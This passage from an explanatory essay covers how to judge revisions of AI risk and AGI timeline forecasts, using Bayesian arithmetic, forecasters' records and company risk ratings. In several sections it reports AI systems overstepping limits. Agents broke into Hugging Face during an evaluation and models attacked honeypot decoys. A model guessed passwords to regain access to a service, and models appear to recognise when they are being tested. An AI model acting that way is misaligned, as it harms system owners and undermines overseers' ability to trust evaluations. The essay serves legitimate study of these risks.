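Later forecasts don't seem to have risen to 1.5%. After August 2025, the institute surveyed 77 people for a second study, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast of the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although o3 had met the virology condition months earlier. The second study used a different panel and a slightly broader definition, which included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The second panel may not have known about o3's result, may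 have thought the test less important than the first panel did, or may have expected safeguards to deal with the danger. Asking the original panel again after the condition was met would have shown whether its members stood by their conditional forecasts.

### Years without a catastrophe

If 2028 passes without a major human-caused epidemic, that one year will be almost no evidence that the warnings were exaggerated or that the safeguards worked, though some people will draw each conclusion.

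If the annual risk is 1.5%, the chance of a quiet year is 98.5%. If the risk is 0.3%, the chance is 99.7%. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a quiet year on the odds that the lower figure is right:

odds after = odds before × (0.997 ÷ 0.985) = odds before × 1.012

One quiet year shifts the odds by about 1.2% towards the lower figure. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely would give the higher one a probability of 49.7% after one quiet year and 47% after ten. It would take about 57 quiet years to double the odds in favour of the lower figure, and neither AI nor the risk will stay the same for that long. A single epidemic would raise the odds of the higher figure fivefold, as much as 133 quiet years would lower them.

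It is even harder to tell a false warning from a successful safeguard. If the warning was false and AI never added any risk, the annual risk is 0.3%. If AI raised the risk to 1.25% and safeguards then lowered it, the annual risk is 0.4%. These figures are so close that it would take about 690 years without the event to double the odds in favor of a false warning. This is an extreme case of the general problem that nobody observes what would have happened without an intervention.

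### Near misses

Forecasters can learn faster from events that happen more often than catastrophes, such as near misses. Suppose there are about 100 near misses (serious failed attempts) for every catastrophe. An annual catastrophe risk of 1.5% then implies an average of 1.5 near misses a year, and a risk of 0.3% implies 0.3. If near misses occur independently, the chance of a year with none is 22% at the higher risk and 74% at the lower. A year with no near misses therefore shifts the odds by a factor of 3.3 towards the lower risk, compared with 1.012 for a year without a catastrophe. Two near misses in a year would shift the odds by a factor of 7.5 towards the higher risk.

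This calculation requires the ratio of near misses to catastrophes, and safeguards change that ratio. A safeguard that stops attacks at the last moment turns catastrophes into near misses, while one that deters attackers reduces both. Better monitoring also reveals more near misses even if the danger hasn't changed. Investigators therefore need to record how far each attempt got and what stopped it. If a safeguard stopped an attempt that would otherwise probably have succeeded, that is evidence that the danger was real and the safeguard worked.

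Developers can also turn a near miss into a repeatable test. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation the agents had been working on and added "honeypots", decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and the newer Astra never did.

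A result of zero in testing does not show that the true rate is zero. If a model shows a behaviour in none of n independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. A hundred tests without the behaviour are therefore compatible with a rate of about 3%. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested.

Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the main weakness was where the company had applied its safeguards, not how strong they were. Once OpenAI had extended those safeguards to internal testing, a forecaster would lower her risk estimate for that testing more than her estimate for public use.

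### Safeguard tests and measured uplift

Forecasters can estimate the share of risk a safeguard removes by testing it directly. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of almost five.

The reduction in risk is likely to be smaller, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker making ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, including classifiers that look for abuse and restrictions on suspicious accounts. A useful safeguard test would let skilled attackers keep trying against all these defences together.

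Evaluators can measure the danger before safeguards in a randomised trial that compares people with and without AI. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Everyone had access to the internet, and half also had mid-2025 LLMs, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute's second panel predicted them:

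| Novices completing all three core tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and LLMs | 27% | 5.2% |

The panel had expected LLMs to more than double the success rate, but the LLMs made no measurable difference. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Much of this revision can be attributed to one trial, because Parry and colleagues recorded the same people's forecasts before and after they saw its results. The forecasters also saw each other's answers, which may explain some of the revision.

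The trial was small given how rarely participants succeeded. The groups were about equal in size, and the percentages correspond to five people who succeeded without LLMs and four who succeeded with them. The 15-point gain the panel expected is therefore very unlikely, but LLMs could still have doubled the success rate. The results also apply only to mid-2025 models.

The panel again stated how future evidence would change its view. If a repeat of the trial found a 25% success rate with LLMs and 5% without, its median forecast of outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, the forecast would be 1.3%. So a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would only roughly double the forecast, presumably because an attacker also needs motive, materials and a way to avoid detection. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets out a simple model for converting capability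 results into risk, using historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. A forecaster who used such a model could revise the laboratory result without changing her assumptions about motive.

### Anthropic's alignment rating

AI developers usually rate risks in words. Anthropic, for example, publishes a system card with each model, describing how it tested the model and what risks it found. One rating covers catastrophic harm from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rates this risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published two months later, rates it as "low".

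*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's main alignment test and was much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits people had set for it. Anthropic had changed the rating before the model came out, in its August *Risk Report* (2026). Someone who compared only the two cards, without these documents, would probably conclude that Opus 5.5 was the more dangerous model.

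Anthropic explained the change in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. It wrote that recently disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it more uncertain. It did not attribute the change to greater capability or weaker safeguards.

Greater uncertainty can raise a risk estimate even if the most likely value stays the same. Suppose a forecaster was sure that the risk was 0.1%. After an incident, she gives a 90% chance that it is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 2%. Her overall estimate is now 0.29%, almost three times as high. If later evidence rules out the 2%, she should go back to 0.1%, but this second revision won't mean that AI has become safer.

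Anthropic had seen milder misbehaviour before the change. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs from internal use, Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. An earlier version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic did not think these occasional actions reflected significant risk, since the model was only trying to finish its task. The later incidents may have weakened that argument, but Anthropic doesn't say which assumption it changed in the summaries in the two September cards.

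The summary of an earlier card, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, mistakenly called the alignment risk "low", while the main text called it "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. Someone tracking only the summaries would see the risk fall in June and rise again in August, although only the August change was a revision.

The August report lets readers trace some causes, because it makes separate claims about models' ability to act covertly, their possible misalignment and the measures that would limit the harm. Comparing each claim with its counterpart in an earlier report could show where Anthropic's argument had changed. The comparison would not show how much each change contributed, since "low" and "very low" aren't numbers and an improvement in one claim could offset a decline in another.

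Anthropic also carries ratings over from one model to the next. It kept the "very low" rating for Opus 5 because the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and did not seem worse aligned. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticised the same approach for an earlier model, arguing that the card was more reassuring than its evidence justified. It questioned whether the behavioural tests measured alignment, partly because models can recognise tests and Anthropic used similar models as judges. If the original assessment was too optimistic, Anthropic may have to change several models' ratings at once, which could look as though they had all become more dangerous.

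### Ratings that stay the same while the method changes

The Opus 5 card also shows that the evidence for a rating can change while the rating stays the same. Anthropic used to test its models on a set of automated research tasks, and a model that failed them clearly could not take over the company's research. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two, so Anthropic no longer relies on these tasks. It still concluded that the model was below its threshold for automated AI research, mainly because staff who used Opus 5 every day found it nowhere near able to replace them. Anthropic also relied on internal measures of research speed, which it publishes only in part, so the new evidence is harder for outsiders to check than the old.

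Anthropic's biological ratings separate capability from safeguards more clearly. Anthropic tests a "helpful-only" version of each model, without safeguards, to find out what the model can do. It treats Opus 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, though it isn't certain that the model can. It then judges that its safeguards make the risk of catastrophe low "but still not negligible". If a future card changes only the risk judgement, readers will know to look for the reason in the safeguards, exposure or method of assessment.

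Anthropic's rating of Opus 5 for help with new kinds of weapons depended heavily on which evidence it used. Opus 5 scored roughly level with Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, but Anthropic considered it the weaker model, partly because of a small trial in which each model had to plan a protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other. Three runs are very little evidence, although the task was closer to real research than the automated tests were. If the two models performed equally well in a larger trial, Anthropic might have to raise Opus 5's rating even though the model had not changed.

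Changed thresholds can also cause confusion. The August report lists updates to Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. When an older card and a newer one each describe a model as "below the threshold", the thresholds may therefore be different.

### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

OpenAI classifies cyber risk mainly by what a model can do before safeguards are applied. It first treated a model as High in February 2026, and gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for Astra. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

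The step from Sol to Astra isn't strictly a revision, because Astra is a new model and Sol is still rated High. OpenAI did revise its assessment of Astra between August and September, using the same definition of Critical both times. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

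Further test results help explain the revision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a version with 20 newer flaws. Astra again did much better than Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a protected operating system. OpenAI ran its own benchmark with the access it gives approved cyber defenders, rather than the restrictions ordinary users face.

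OpenAI reported its safeguard tests separately, so readers can tell that the higher classification came from capability rather than weaker safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also lists the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, and the evidence about Astra as separate reasons for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, but did not estimate the remaining risk. Readers therefore can't tell whether Astra is more or less dangerous in use than Sol was. If refusals were the only safeguard, and risk were proportional to the share of jailbreaks that got through, Astra's better refusals would cut the risk by a factor of about 4.8. Astra would then be safer than Sol only if its greater skill had raised the risk before safeguards by less than that factor. The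 ratings High and Critical don't show how large that increase was.

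## Telling a sound revision from an excuse

Any legitimate reason for revising a forecast can also be used to excuse a bad forecast. If a forecaster's date for an AI milestone passes without it happening, she can say that companies spent less than she assumed, that a pause held them back or that a benchmark was misleading. Some input always turns out differently from what she assumed, so she can blame that instead of her reasoning. If she kept her model, someone can rerun it with the true inputs and see how much of the error came from the wrong ones. Many forecasts come from judgement alone, and their readers have to look at how the numbers moved over time and what the forecaster said beforehand would move them.

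### How experts defend failed predictions

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He also asked experts whose predictions had failed what they made of it. Many kept their theories and used defences such as these:

- An outside shock: the theory was sound, but something that nobody could have foreseen got in the way.
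- Almost right: the predicted outcome nearly happened. Some experts who had expected hardline Communists to keep control of the Soviet Union argued that the coup of August 1991 had come close to succeeding.
- Only the timing was off: the outcome is still on its way.

Tetlock could check how far these experts ought to have changed their minds, because he had asked some of them in advance how likely each outcome was under their own theory and under a rival one. Suppose an expert is 70% sure of her theory, which gives an event an 80% chance, while the rival theory gives it 40%. If the event doesn't happen, Bayes' rule takes her confidence down to 44%:

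0.7 × 0.2 ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.44

An expert who blames a shock and keeps her confidence at 65% is not making the revision she had committed to. Tetlock found that experts who had been right changed their confidence by roughly the amount they had committed to, while experts who had been wrong changed theirs by much less.

These defences are sometimes true. Hansen's 1988 climate projection assumed more halocarbons than the world released, partly because countries had agreed to phase many of them out. The Soviet coup may have come close to succeeding. Tetlock accepted that any single defence could be correct, but he noticed that experts used them to explain failed predictions and hardly ever said that a successful one had almost been wrong, even though luck must help forecasters about as often as it hurts them.

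The timing defence is weaker when the forecast was about timing. Someone who predicts that Quebec will one day leave Canada can reasonably ask for more time, but an 80% chance of automated coding by the end of 2027 is a claim about the date. If that date passes without it, the forecaster was wrong about most of what she claimed.

### Revisions that follow a pattern

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a statistical test in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). If a forecaster knows that she will probably raise her forecast next month, she should raise it now. Her past revisions should therefore be no help in predicting her next one. Write r(t) for the revision at time t:

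r(t) = a + b × r(t − 1) + error

For an efficient forecaster, a and b are both zero. If b is positive, she takes in news too slowly, so one upward revision tends to follow another. If b is negative, she overreacts and then has to reverse part of each revision. Nordhaus found that the forecasts he examined mostly took in news too slowly.

The test works for averages and probabilities, but AI forecasters usually publish medians, and a rational forecaster's median can drift. Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving each year. The median arrival date starts at year 7 and moves to year 8 if the first year passes without the milestone, which happens nine times out of ten. The average arrival date still passes the test. It starts at year 10, then moves to year 11 nine times out of ten and to year 1 otherwise, and those average to 10. So a median that slips a year for every year that passes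 doesn't by itself show that the forecaster did anything wrong. The test works much better on probabilities of arrival by a fixed date.

### Too much movement, or too little

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a test for a series of probabilities about one event. They compared how much the probability moves with how much uncertainty it removes, measuring uncertainty as p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster,

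expected sum of (change in p)² = expected fall in p(1 − p)

To prove this, let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's. A rational forecaster's q equals p on average, so the average of (q − p)² is the average of q² minus p². Today's uncertainty is p − p², and tomorrow's is on average p minus the average of q². The average fall in uncertainty is therefore also the average of q² minus p². Adding up the days gives the result for the whole series.

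Take a forecaster who gives an event these probabilities over five months:

| Forecast | Change | Change squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | | |
| 0.7 | +0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | +0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 0.54 |

Her uncertainty fell by only 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. Her forecast moved more than thirteen times as much as expected from that reduction, so she is probably overreacting to each piece of news.

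One series proves little, though, because movement and uncertainty reduction are equal only on average. A rational forecaster who starts at 0.5 can reach 0.7 at most five times in seven, since otherwise her later forecasts would average more than 0.5. By the same reasoning, she can then fall to 0.4 at most half the time, climb to 0.8 at most half the time and fall to 0.3 at most two times in seven. Multiplying these limits gives at most a 5.1% chance of the whole sequence. Out of a hundred rational forecasters, up to five could swing this much, and a critic who searches for the worst record will find one of them. A fair test averages the gap between movement and uncertainty reduction over many questions. Forecasts on AI questions tend to move together, so twenty questions may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

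Forecasters can also move too little. If a forecaster goes from 0.5 to certainty in ten steps of 0.05, their total movement is 0.025, while their uncertainty falls by 0.25. Forecasters who respond to each piece of evidence against their forecast with an excuse and a small concession will produce this pattern. The test can't show whether any particular excuse was true.

### Updates that a forecaster can see coming

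The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the same rule to worries about AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Many people expect AI to become far more capable and expect to be more frightened when it does. Carlsmith argued that they should be more frightened already. If someone thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will automate research by 2030, and knows that she would then put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, her estimate today should be at least 0.6 × 20%, or 12%. If she says 5%, she hasn't fully accounted for a development she already expects.

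Mowshowitz objected on similar grounds when forecasters shortened their timelines sharply after METR's report on Anthropic. His argument holds only to the extent that they expected METR's findings, because forecasters should revise their forecasts when findings surprise them.

A forecaster may also know the likely direction of her next revision without breaking the rule. In autumn 2025, Redwood Research published a set of AI predictions whose author expected to move towards later dates if 2026 went as he thought it would. In a footnote citing Carlsmith, he noted that this was consistent because there was a smaller chance of a large move towards earlier dates. For example, an 80% chance of lowering a probability by two points balances a 20% chance of raising it by eight.

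### Two forecasters' records

The AI Futures Project has published Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The dates 2070 and 2050 in Kokotajlo's column are rough conversions of the probability he gave to human-level AI by 2040.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
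| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Leaving out Lifland's shift within 2035, the table contains 13 pairs of consecutive revisions by the same person. In 11 of them, both revisions went in the same direction. If each direction were a coin toss, 11 or more matches would occur about 1% of the time. Both men then brought their Automated Coder dates forward in April 2026 and again in August.

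This looks like the gradual updating that Nordhaus found, but the evidence is weaker than the 1% figure suggests. The two men work together and react to the same news, so their revisions aren't independent. Kokotajlo's forecasts also weren't all for the same event. His November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", and one of his later figures was for the automation of nearly all remote jobs. The passing of time explains a little of the 2025 drift to later dates, but it doesn't explain why Lifland moved to an earlier date five times in a row.

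Lifland's notes suggest a reason. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them, and over four years he gave up that discount. Some of his explanations are unusually frank. In July 2022 he wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress" on two benchmarks, and offered no defence. He has forgotten exactly why he moved in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Colleagues' opinions can put pressure on a forecaster, but they are evidence only if the colleagues know something relevant.

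Kokotajlo's explanation of a forecast revision in February 2025 shows how hard it is to identify one's own reasons. He mainly credited an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had developed, but added that he probably found it convincing because events such as a slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions.

Both men's medians were already later than 2027 when they published *AI 2027*, so their forecasts weren't necessarily wrong if events move more slowly than the scenario. But a commenter in *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* complained that a scenario faster than its authors expected is annoying to evaluate. He also thought its accuracy about mid-2025 deserved little praise, because even a hardcore sceptic would probably not have made much larger errors over so short a period. A correct prediction is good evidence for a forecaster's view only if people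 who disagree with her would have predicted something else.

### Forecasts for 2025

A larger group left a record that outsiders can score. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, most of them with a few years' experience in AI, to predict what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the outcomes:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
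| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

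Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters had been mostly right about benchmarks, which is a little generous. It called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on an outcome of 66.3%, then corrected that figure to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error.

The biggest error was on revenue. One possible excuse that Epoch AI tested was that forecasters had misread the question and predicted total revenue for the year, which would be lower than the annualised figure in December. But the survey had given them annualised figures to start from. Of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly had annualised revenue in mind and only two clearly didn't.

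The other excuse, that the starting figure was out of date, is true. The $4.7 billion was OpenAI's revenue figure from August 2024, and the correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $21.8 billion from the correct starting figure, still $8.6 billion too low. The outdated figure therefore accounts for $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold.

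Epoch AI also considered whether faulty problems had held down scores on SWE-bench Verified, where forecasters were too optimistic. It doubted this, because separate analyses estimated that only 5–10% of the problems were faulty, and the many models it had run had solved 87% of them between them. It suggested that the shortfall might just be chance.

Forecasters can fairly defend some forecasts by saying that an unlikely thing happened. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did. Things with a 30% chance happen often. The same people gave 60% and 65% to increases in two other categories, which also happened, and if the three were independent, the chance of all of them was about 12%. These probabilities alone don't show poor judgment. The written explanations are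 stronger evidence of a mistake, because many respondents didn't expect models to give non-experts real help in making such weapons, and Epoch AI judges that they were wrong about that.

These results can't settle who is right about AGI. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that a person may have long timelines because she thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to general ability, not because she expects low scores. Its example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has publicly argued for timelines of several decades.

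In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress. Earlier, in the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts had given an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and generalist forecasters had given 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. An expert who fails to predict such results and keeps her median forecast for AGI at 2050 can defend herself by saying that benchmarks are weak evidence. That defence is reasonable if she held this view before the results came in, but it is an excuse if she had earlier cited low scores as a reason for late dates.

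### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic is the clearest example of an AI company with a dated forecast to defend. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It uses the term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do on a computer, works alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies.

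Redwood Research found three versions of this forecast, some stronger than others. Anthropic's blog post says "we expect" such systems by then. Its formal submission says that they "could emerge" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. The blog post also cites an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which says 2026 is possible but that there are ways it could take much longer. None of the three gives a probability, which makes a failure easier to excuse. Suppose someone thinks Anthropic's view is as likely to be right as Redwood's, which gave powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then and Anthropic's forecast meant 50%, her confidence in Anthropic's view should fall from 50% to 35%. If the forecast meant 25%, her confidence should fall only to 44%. If powerful AI does arrive by then, her confidence should rise to 89% if the forecast meant 50%, or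 81% if it meant 25%.

Redwood Research therefore wrote down what would prove the forecast wrong. It inferred that powerful AI could do almost all AI research without human help, almost all the remote research work of a typical company or laboratory in most scientific fields, and the great majority of remote office jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. Since Anthropic had published almost no milestones for the time in between, Redwood also sketched a path that would lead to powerful AI by March 2027, mainly by compressing the timetable of *AI 2027*:

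| Date | Speedup of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most day-long engineering tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | All or nearly all AI research |

Redwood's author expected a speedup of only 1.75 times by the end of 2026, with AI typically completing tasks nearly a day long. He said that if the path held through June, he would raise his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the path, he would shorten his timelines and thought Anthropic should probably lengthen its own, so the same evidence could justify opposite revisions.

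Progress in 2026 was faster than he expected, but how much faster depends on the measure. Staff surveys at Anthropic put the speedup at 4 times and later at 12 times, which would place the company on or ahead of the path. The AI Futures Project used METR's figures to estimate a speedup of only about 1.7 times, but that was for overall progress, which AI speeds up less than it does engineers' work. METR also wrote, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. But according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Redwood had defined the speedup carefully but had not said who should measure it or how, so each side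 can still choose the figure it prefers.

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Redwood judged that the 90% prediction had not come true on time, though it called the situation complicated. Amodei later said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, and Anthropic put Claude's share of its own merged code for May 2026 at over 80%. It is therefore fair to say that only the timing was off. But that does little to support the larger forecast, because Redwood found that staff reported speedups of only 20–40% even when AI was writing a large share of their code.

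Amodei's later statements about powerful AI are less definite than his 2025 forecast. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". One to two years from January 2026 runs from the start of 2027 to the start of 2028, so he could have meant the date he forecast in 2025 or one up to a year later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him asking readers, in the same essay, to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing in about 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that such AI "will arrive" within two years and called this perhaps his most explicit prediction yet, but "will" is a much stronger claim than the "could" in his essay.

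His warning in September 2026 was about a different outcome. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that he thought AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. That could happen without powerful AI, so the warning should not count as a revision of the earlier forecast.

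Tao Lin, who works on safety at Anthropic, gave a clearer date in November. According to IT之家's *Anthropic研究员预测2027年底AI在几乎所有领域超越顶尖专家* (2026), he expects AI to match or beat the world's top experts in almost every field by the end of 2027. He doesn't speak for the company, but his date is about half a year after Redwood's deadline, so someone inside Anthropic can be very optimistic about AI and still expect the official forecast to fail.

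### Agreeing on the rules beforehand

A forecaster can guard against making excuses by writing down in advance which observations would change her forecast, and by how much. Her planned revisions, weighted by how likely she thinks each observation is, must average out to her current forecast, so she can't plan to revise only upward. Suppose she gives a 40% chance of a milestone by the end of 2028. She thinks there is a 25% chance of a strong result on a new benchmark, which would raise her forecast to 60%. A weak result must then lower it to about 33%, because 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 33% is about 40%. If she plans to stay at 40% after a weak result, her planned forecasts average 45%, so her forecast should already be 45%.

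It also helps to work out in advance how much delay an excuse could explain. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by the forecast date, Anthropic's staff may blame the company's six-week pretraining delay and 14-day waiting period. Lifland's model puts the combined delay at under three weeks. Even adding the full eight weeks moves Redwood's deadline only from 1 July to 26 August 2027. A longer or wider slowdown would justify a later deadline, but anyone who wants one should calculate it when the slowdown happens, before seeing whether the forecast would fail without it.

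Forecasters should examine their successes as closely as their failures. Mitchell's 1970 climate projection looked right until Hausfather and colleagues corrected its inputs. If they had rechecked only the projections that missed, it would still count as a success. The same goes for new evidence. A forecaster who looks for flaws in a study that found AI slowed programmers down should spend as long looking for flaws in a staff survey that found AI made them four times as productive.

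Someone other than the forecaster should judge why a forecast failed, because the forecaster has an interest in the answer. Complete independence is rare. The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* itself, and it also helped write Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey. METR is more independent of Anthropic, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish about the causes of the company's speedup. An easier arrangement is to give two outsiders the old forecast, its stated assumptions and the later data, and ask each to identify the causes of the miss before hearing the forecaster's explanation. If the two disagree, the evidence is probably insufficient to establish the cause, and the forecaster shouldn't claim otherwise.

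## What a record of revisions should contain

In January 2026 Eli Lifland tried to reconstruct how his forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had changed, and wrote that he had forgotten most of his reasons for two of the revisions. The first moved his median from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 by January 2024, when he answered a survey for a scenario workshop. He guessed that fast progress, such as GPT-4, was the reason. The second moved it to 2035 by mid-2024. Together, the two revisions account for 15 of the 29 years by which his median moved between 2021 and April 2025.

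Kokotajlo's record has different gaps. The AI Futures Project found no numbers for 2013 to 2017, and it inferred several later medians from remarks on other subjects. For example, the February 2024 figure comes from a comment about when he expected to need his money. Where only a year was available, Lifland plotted the middle of that year, which can misplace a forecast by up to six months and the revision between two such forecasts by up to a year.

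Poor records also mislead other people. When several newspapers compared the wrong pair of dates, the group admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Four papers also treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the default parameters were Lifland's and were labeled as his. The group has since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default.

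### Rules in intelligence, statistics and central banking

US intelligence analysts have to explain their changes of mind. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires them to state whether each major judgement agrees with earlier published analysis, departs from it or covers a new topic. The explanation can be short, but it must not be boilerplate and should make clear how "new information or different reasoning" led to the judgement. Those two causes correspond roughly to a new observation and a corrected model. Analysts don't have to estimate how much each contributed.

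Other parts of the directive are useful to forecasters too. Analysts should keep evidence separate from assumptions and, where appropriate, name the indicators that would change their judgement. They should also tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

The directive also assigns percentage ranges to probability words, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 80–95% for "very likely". An analyst who moves from 56% to 79% can keep the same word, but one who moves from 79% to 81% has to change it. If a record contains only words, as AI companies' risk ratings usually do, some large revisions won't show up and some small ones will look larger than they are.

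British government statisticians follow a Code of Practice, and each department publishes a policy for applying it. ONS, the national statistics office, quotes a passage that tells statisticians to be clear about the scale, nature, cause and impact of every revision or correction. The passage in the policy from DSIT, the science and technology department, mentions only nature and scale. A forecaster who met only the DSIT requirements could announce that a date had moved by two years without explaining why.

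The departments also differ on what a correction is. The culture department's *Revisions and Corrections Policy* (DCMS, 2026) distinguishes scheduled revisions, which bring in new data or better methods on a pre-announced date, from corrections of errors. For the health department (DHSC), an unscheduled correction can also result from unexpected new data or an unforeseen change of method. Under DHSC's wording, a forecaster who moved a predicted date between her regular updates because of a surprising test result would be issuing a correction, even if she had made no mistake. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by recording the timing and cause of each change separately.

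The Bank of England had trouble learning from its errors. After badly underestimating the inflation of 2021 and 2022, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) found that staff started each quarterly forecast from the previous one and made small adjustments. Members of the committee that sets interest rates then added their own judgements, for example that inflation was feeding into wages more persistently than the models implied. Staff usually added these to the judgements from earlier rounds.

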